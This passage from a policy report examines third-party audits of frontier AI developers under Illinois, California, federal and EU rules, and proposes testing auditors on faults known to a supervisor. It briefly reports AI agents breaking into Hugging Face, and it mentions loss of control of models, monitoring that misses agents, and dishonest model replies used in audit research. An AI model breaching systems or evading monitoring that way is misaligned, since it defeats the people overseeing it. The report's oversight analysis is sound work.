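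If passed, the federal FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of these laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

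### Pledges, drafts and the European code

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is only a pledge, and it leaves the assessors' qualifications and independence undefined.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before having to defend the decision.

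The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks. They can skip this testing if a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it means the shortage excuses developers from outside testing.

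| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, audits from 2028 | Law, criteria due by 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary code |
| What outsiders check | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Internal controls, if a company wants an audit | Compliance with a framework that meets federal minimums | Whether safeguards are adequate | Models, for large-scale risks |
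| Who appoints and pays | Developer | Company that wants the audit | Developer | Developer appoints; regulations would cover funding | Developer appoints |
| Access | Necessary materials | Silent | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems | Adequate access to the model and information |
| Supervision of auditors | Silent | State designation | Silent | Federal licence and optional repeat assessments | No licence |
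| Publication | Redacted report | Silent on reports about particular companies | Redacted report | Redacted report; officials can see the full one | Summary where necessary |
| Consequences for developers | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The same, plus possible suspension of a model | Possible fines under the AI Act |

The table leaves out Virginia's law because it only orders a study. It also leaves out the accord and Anthropic's draft because they are too vague or unfinished to compare.

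Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels, a scale for grading audits that a law could refer to. At the first level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on information from the company, much as in the best outside testing today. At the fourth level, they verify the company's claims continuously and could detect deliberate deception, so even rival governments could rely on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as an early goal for the most advanced ones. No law in the table specifies a level. An auditor could probably satisfy the Illinois law with work near the bottom of the scale, and readers of the audit might not realise how little assurance it gives.

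### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required bias audits of some AI software used in hiring and promotion since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to stop using software with a low ratio.

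In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law doesn't cover. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. For example, the software's score must count for more than any other factor or be able to overrule the others. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets this definition, and an outsider can't see how a manager weighs a score.

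This discretion could also explain the good results. An employer that sees a bad ratio can give the software slightly less weight and decide that it no longer needs to publish. It has a reason to do so, because publication might help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The city did little to find violations. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

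The laws for frontier developers avoid much of the problem with scope. A company can't easily hide that it has over $500 million in revenue, and Illinois will publish a list of the developers that register. But developers will still have discretion over what they promise in their frameworks, which auditor they hire and what they redact. New York's experience suggests that many will use that discretion.

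### Six predictions

These predictions, except those about the FRONTIER Act, assume that the Illinois law survives. The percentages are rough judgements, not the output of a model.

**Nearly every Illinois audit will report substantial compliance.** There is about an 85 per cent chance that at least nine in ten of the reports from 2028 and 2029 will do so. If eight developers each have two audits, two adverse reports would be enough to refute this forecast. The best evidence for it comes from Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the plants they inspected reported far fewer breaches than back-checks found. The Joint Commission's reluctance to deny hospitals accreditation also supports it. A high pass rate wouldn't by itself show that the auditors were lenient, because developers are audited against frameworks they wrote themselves and should find them easy to follow. But there is about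 a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2031 a regulator, court or second auditor will show that at least one of these audits missed a serious breach. AI auditors may be stricter than those in Gujarat because there are so few developers that each report will get far more attention than a textile plant's did, and an evaluator could lose its reputation over one bad audit.

**Written controls will improve more than safeguards do.** This is about 70 per cent likely. In the South African trial, hospitals' scores on the accreditor's standards rose far more than independent measures of their care did. The prediction would be wrong if outside testers found that safeguards had become much harder to get past at developers covered by the law, but not at similar developers just below the revenue threshold. But written controls may matter more at an AI developer than in a hospital, because one rule that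 stops the release of a dangerous model protects everyone the model might have harmed, while handwashing depends on thousands of decisions by individual staff.

**Random repeat assessments would probably make verifiers report more problems.** If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the government has a different organisation repeat a random sample of assessments, there is about a 70 per cent chance that verifiers will report a larger number of serious problems per assessment in the two years after the checks begin than in the year before. American financial auditors became more willing to report weaknesses once the PCAOB could inspect them. No increase, or an increase consisting mainly of false alarms, would count against the prediction. The main reason for doubt is that few people outside the developers have the necessary skills, so the second team might be less capable than the first or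 consist of its former colleagues. The first team would then have little reason to fear the checks.

**Most serious findings in Illinois will probably get no specific public response.** Casper and colleagues found such responses to 14 per cent of significant-risk findings about AI models. There is about a 75 per cent chance that fewer than half of the serious problems in the first two years of Illinois reports will get one, because the law doesn't require a reply. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines would probably do better, as repeat visits did in Norway. The factories in Bangladesh took years to repair their buildings, but an AI developer can sometimes fix its software for every user in a day, so it may make many repairs without announcing them.

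**Most serious incidents will involve a weakness that the previous audit didn't report.** This is about 70 per cent likely to be true of the critical safety incidents that audited developers report to Illinois by the end of 2030. Accreditors of American hospitals missed serious faults at most of the hospitals that had them, and AI systems change much faster than hospitals. The prediction will be wrong if auditors had identified the weakness beforehand in at least half the cases. This will be hard to check, because Illinois exempts incident reports from public disclosure and officials may see only redacted audits. Stored models and electronic logs could help AI auditors find more faults than hospital accreditors, because they preserve far more of what happened between visits than hospital records do. The number of incidents could also be misleading, because the harms are so rare and extreme.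 An audit that prevented one catastrophe would be worth having even if it missed every smaller incident.

**Illinois will rarely use its fines.** There is about an 80 per cent chance that the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, will obtain no more than one penalty for a missing audit or a breached framework by the end of 2030. Hospital accreditors rarely withdraw accreditation, and Gujarat's regulator seldom punished small breaches. However, the few frontier developers are all famous, so a case against one would attract much more publicity than a case against a small employer in New York. That publicity could make an elected attorney general keener to bring a case.

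### Is an imperfect mandate better than none?

Supporters of these laws argue that auditors will become more capable once companies have to hire them. An evaluator can't safely recruit many specialists now, because developers might not invite it back, but a yearly requirement would give it steadier work. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on the Illinois law, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, so auditors could gain some experience early. Legislators can tighten the rules once they have seen where the first audits fell short.

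Two earlier audit systems give this argument some support, though both stayed weak for a long time. Gujarat's audits were nearly worthless for years, but because the system already existed, researchers could test a better version without creating a new one. That test came 13 years after the audits began. American law has required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, but Congress added strong supervision of the auditors only in 2002, about 70 years later, when it created the PCAOB.

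The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. It points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed as a result of auditing Enron. But Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and Congress evidently didn't think the threat of collapse was enough to keep the remaining firms honest. An AI auditor, too, might lose its reputation only after the disaster its audit was meant to prevent.

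Critics reply that a bad audit can be worse than none, because people trust it. Suppose a bank's own tests catch half of the dangerous faults in the AI models it buys, while a new official audit catches 30 per cent. If the bank keeps its tests, the two together catch

1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65 per cent,

as long as they miss faults independently. If the bank relies on the audit instead, it catches only 30 per cent and is worse off than before the law. A weak law could also delay a better one, because developers could tell legislators that they already undergo independent audits.

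Both arguments would apply even if auditors were completely honest, because their methods are unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. Supporters can reply that auditors will improve their methods only by using them, and critics that auditors shouldn't tell the public a company has complied while they are still learning how to check.

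The supporters have the better argument if an audit's limits are clear to everyone who relies on it and legislators keep revising the law. California's decision not to let a certificate protect developers from lawsuits helps with the first condition. Illinois has made a start on the second by requiring its emergency management agency, from January 2029, to report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend any changes the law needs. But the agency will work from audit reports that the developers have redacted. Legislators could fix this by giving it the full reports.

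## Measuring whether an AI audit regime works

Reading every audit report would not tell Illinois's emergency management agency whether the audits had made AI safer. That would require comparing audited developers with similar unaudited ones, or one way of auditing with another. Comparing the number of serious incidents could take decades to show a benefit, because there are so few large developers. Researchers could learn much sooner whether auditors notice and report faults, by testing them on faults that someone else already knows about.

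### Why incident counts are too slow

Suppose each developer averages two serious incidents a year without audits, and audits reduce this by 20 per cent, to 1.6. A researcher follows a group of audited developers and an unaudited group of the same size. Following one developer for one year gives one developer-year of data.

Statisticians often assume that such counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently and at a steady average rate. Gu, Ng and colleagues, in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, compare several ways to test whether two such rates differ. When the researcher follows both groups for the same time, one of their formulas for the amount of data needed simplifies to

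n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²,

where n is the number of developer-years in each group, and a and b are the two incident rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent if audits make no difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. With rates of 2 and 1.6,

n = 7.85 × 3.6 ÷ 0.16 ≈ 177.

With seven developers in each group, the study would take about 25 years. If there were only seven developers altogether, it would take about 50, whether the researcher split them into two groups or followed all seven for 25 years before and 25 years after audits began. About 640 serious incidents would have happened by the end.

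Early results could easily be misleading. After three years with seven developers in each group, the study would have only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting the reduction. Even if the audits were working, there would be roughly a one in six chance that the audited developers had more incidents than the others.

The wait could be much longer, because laws count only the worst incidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's definition, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. If each developer averaged one reportable incident every ten years, detecting a 20 per cent reduction would take about 3,500 developer-years of data in each group.

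The formula's assumptions are also optimistic. If one weakness typically causes two incidents, the researcher needs about twice as much data. The incident rate is unlikely to stay steady either, since developers keep releasing more capable models to more people. A before-and-after comparison could therefore make useful audits look harmful, which is a good reason to compare developers in the same years instead.

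Incident counts are still worth keeping because they could reveal a very large effect. If audits cut the rate from two incidents per developer per year to one, the study would need only 24 developer-years in each group, or about three and a half years with seven developers in each.

### Testing auditors on known faults

Suppose a supervisor knows that a developer's safeguards fail when a user writes in a rare language, and that the developer's monitoring system ignores one group of AI agents. The supervisor doesn't tell the auditor, then checks whether the audit report mentions either fault.

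The supervisor could use such faults to compare two ways of appointing auditors. Say that auditors chosen by developers report 40 per cent of the known faults, and auditors assigned by the supervisor report 80 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives

n = 7.85 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4)² ≈ 20

faults in each group. With six known faults at each of seven developers, one yearly round of audits would supply 42, about enough for both groups. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, and a more cautious test would need nearer 30 in each group.

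This test is quick only because the assumed difference is so large. To distinguish auditors who find 40 per cent of faults from auditors who find 50 per cent, the supervisor would need about 385 faults in each group. A difference of 40 percentage points is still plausible, given how much the new rules in Gujarat reduced false reporting.

The formula also assumes that finding one fault makes an auditor no more or less likely to find another. In practice, a skilled team will probably find most of the faults at a developer and a weak team will miss most of them. Suppose each audit contains six known faults, and results within an audit have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the team finds all or none. The supervisor then needs

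1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5

times as many faults, or about 50 in each group. That would take two or three yearly rounds, which is still far quicker than counting incidents.

If auditors found most of the known faults, that wouldn't prove that audits reduce harm. The unknown faults may be harder to find, and the developer may not fix what the auditors report. A low detection rate would be more conclusive, because auditors who miss 60 per cent of the known faults can't offer much assurance about the rest.

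Researchers have already used tasks with known answers to study how much access auditors need. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained more than 3,000 small models for two auditing tasks. For a third, they used four large language models with a collection of honest and dishonest replies. The auditor was a small neural network. They varied its size, the number of queries it could make and its access to each model's internal workings, then checked its answers against the known ones.

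Seeing inside the model was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's response to one question as its response to another, but more queries and a larger neural network as the auditor mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups of people differently. A supervisor could run a similar test with human teams by giving them the same faults to find and changing one condition at a time. Because the neural networks had no clients, the study can inform decisions about access but not about who should pay.

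### A procedure for testing the regime

A fuller study would combine known faults with other measurements. It could have seven steps:

1. **Publish the analysis plan.** The plan should name the main measure and the groups to compare before anyone collects results. Otherwise, researchers could highlight whichever indicator happened to look good by chance.
2. **Record a baseline.** Researchers should test developers' safeguards and measure how quickly they repair faults before audits become compulsory. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Levi and colleagues, but the audits start a year later, so there is time to do this. Early 2027 would be better than late 2027, because developers will probably start preparing for their first audit during the year and a late baseline would hide any improvement from that.
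3. **Assign auditors at random where the law allows.** Illinois lets developers choose, so researchers there would need developers that volunteered to accept a random auditor from a list of qualified ones. They could assign specialists separately for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the monitoring of internal AI agents, which would give 21 assignments a year with seven developers. A government that phases in a new duty could instead choose the order at random, as in the Norwegian sepsis trial.
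4. **Include faults known to the supervisor but not to the auditor.** They should vary in type and seriousness, and the supervisor should decide beforehand what counts as finding one. A vague remark that "monitoring could be improved" shouldn't count as finding an unmonitored group of agents.
5. **Back-check a random sample.** A second team should repeat some of the auditor's ordinary tests, as engineers did in Gujarat. The sample must include passes, because a regime that rechecks only adverse findings will discover false alarms but never missed hazards.
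6. **Give two teams the same evidence.** Each team should judge the same documents and test results without seeing the other's conclusions. If they disagree, the cause is their judgement or the wording of the standard, since neither team had better access.
7. **Track the time to repair.** The clock should start when the auditor reports a fault and stop only when someone outside the developer has tested the repair.

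Researchers should include unfinished repairs when they measure how long developers take to repair faults. If a developer repairs six of ten faults in an average of 30 days and never repairs the other four, the average for completed repairs looks excellent. The share of faults still open after 90 days would include those four.

Collecting the baseline is the most urgent step, because nobody can do it later. For example, the Center for Democracy & Technology says New York City's law on hiring software appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. That claim would be much easier to check if the city had recorded, before the law took effect, which employers used such software and how its scores differed between groups.

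### How each indicator can mislead

Every indicator in such a study can improve for a bad reason or get worse for a good one.

| What changes | Encouraging explanation | Discouraging explanation | How to tell which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report more incidents | They hide fewer of them | More incidents happened | Search a sample of logs for unreported incidents |
| More audits end in a pass | Developers became safer | Auditors became softer | Back-check a sample of passes |
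| Auditors report more faults | They became better at finding them | Developers became less safe, or auditors now list trivial faults | Compare auditors' results on known faults |
| Auditors find more of the known faults | Their skills improved | They learned which faults the supervisor likes to use | Introduce new kinds of fault |
| Two teams agree more often | The standard became clearer | Both pass almost everything | Measure agreement on items with known faults |
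| Developers repair faults faster | They take findings more seriously | Auditors report easier faults, or accept promises as repairs | Retest repairs and compare faults of similar difficulty |

The number of reported incidents is especially likely to mislead people in the first years of a law. Suppose developers have 20 incidents in the year before audits begin and report 30 per cent of them, or six. The next year they have 12 incidents and report 75 per cent, or nine. Reports have risen by half while incidents have fallen by 40 per cent, so someone who saw only the reports could easily conclude that the law had failed.

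Incident definitions can distort the count too. According to Goyal and colleagues, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's existing law, which defines critical incidents narrowly. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would count any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. If the bill replaced the state laws, the number of reportable incidents could jump without any change in safety.

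For pass rates, back-checks can separate safer developers from softer auditors. Suppose auditors pass 70 of 100 requirements in the first year and 90 in the second, and back-checks show that 5 per cent of passes were wrong in the first year and 25 per cent in the second. If every failure was deserved, the number of requirements that developers really met was

70 × 0.95 = 66.5 in the first year and 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 in the second.

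Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from auditors becoming less strict. But a second team doing back-checks could miss the same faults as the first if both had the same training, so the supervisor should test the second team on known faults as well.

Known faults stop being a useful test if auditors learn to expect them. Goyal and colleagues found that giving their simulated auditors more access to the model didn't always help with kinds of lie the auditors hadn't trained on. Human auditors could similarly become very good at finding last year's faults, so the supervisor should hold back some new kinds of fault for later tests.

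### Cost, secrecy and security

Studying the audits would add to the cost of auditing, and auditors and developers could object to that. Brundage and colleagues point out that audits cost more when they provide more assurance. Repeating only a sample of each audit would limit the added cost. If an audit costs $2 million and repeating a fifth of it costs $400,000, back-checks at seven developers would cost $2.8 million a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the developers' combined revenue, since the Illinois law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, although legislators might have to specify that this includes evaluating it.

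The shortage of experts is a harder problem than the cost. A specialist who is repeating an old audit can't work on a new one, and an incompetent second team would make the results worthless. A small study with good teams would therefore be better than routine back-checks by whoever was available. Brundage and colleagues want immediate investment in audit pilots, and adding known faults to those pilots would need few extra people.

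Developers will also worry about secrecy. OpenAI's terms for the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggest how restrictive developers might be. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Researchers couldn't carry out back-checks under such terms.

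However, much of the study needs less secret information than an audit does. To calculate how many known faults the auditors found, a statistician needs only a list of which faults, identified by number, appeared in which reports. The supervisor can then publish that auditors found 12 of 20 known faults without describing any of them. Back-checks require real access, but Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of a team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

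Security is the most serious objection to testing auditors on known faults, because a supervisor could endanger people by planting a fault in a working system or keeping quiet about a real one. The supervisor should tell the developer about a dangerous fault immediately, then test auditors on a stored copy of the faulty system after the repair. For faults in procedures, the supervisor could give auditors old records that still show the fault. Auditors would probably realise that a stored copy was a test and might work harder on it, so their score would be an upper estimate of what they find in ordinary audits. As few people as possible should see the list of faults, because even after repairs it could help criminals attack other companies' systems that had the same weaknesses.

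### Who could run the study

An auditing firm shouldn't judge its own accuracy, and a developer shouldn't choose the faults used to test its own auditor. The agency that runs the regime also has an interest in good results, but it has the legal powers and secure facilities that outside researchers lack. The best arrangement would probably resemble the one in Gujarat, where university researchers designed and analysed the study, the regulator provided its authority, and separate engineers did the back-checks. A legislature's auditors could check that the agency had not interfered.

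None of the American laws passed in 2026 to promote outside AI audits requires a study like this. Illinois's yearly reports will include totals of the incidents its officials have reviewed, but the law doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults the auditors miss. It also exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests, so outside researchers would need the state's cooperation.

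California's SB 813 requires the organisations it designates to report each year on their methods and on changes in funding that affect their independence. A state agency must also review its criteria regularly, but it could do so without testing any auditors. Because the audits are voluntary, a comparison of audited and unaudited companies would suffer from the selection effect. The companion law's registry of auditors, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), would at least let researchers draw a random sample of auditors. An earlier version of that law, the California Assembly's *AB 1405*, also included a website for reporting auditors' misconduct. Complaints can expose a dishonest auditor, but a lack of them proves little, since most people affected by a bad audit will never know about it.

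The FRONTIER Act comes closest to building in an evaluation. It would allow repeat assessments and require developers and verifiers to keep full reports and supporting evidence for at least five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry. The bill doesn't require the office to check whether verifiers' assessments are accurate or make AI safer, but Congress could add that task without creating a new institution.

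Government AI institutes don't seem to have announced a controlled study of an audit regime either, though academics have begun to test audit methods. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note that few existing resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they work in practice. In early tests of their framework, they found signs that it was usable in different organisations and could identify problems specific to a system. But the people who design a method aren't ideal judges of it, and a method that works in a pilot may work less well when a developer is paying for the audit and could face a fine.

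Virginia has the best opportunity to plan an evaluation from the start, because it has no audit regime yet. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a commission to evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for AI verifiers, with findings due by 1 November 2026 (Williams Mullen, 2026). The commission can only predict the framework's impact, but if legislators take up a licensing bill in 2027, they could require baseline measurements before the first audit and let the state assign some of the auditors at random.
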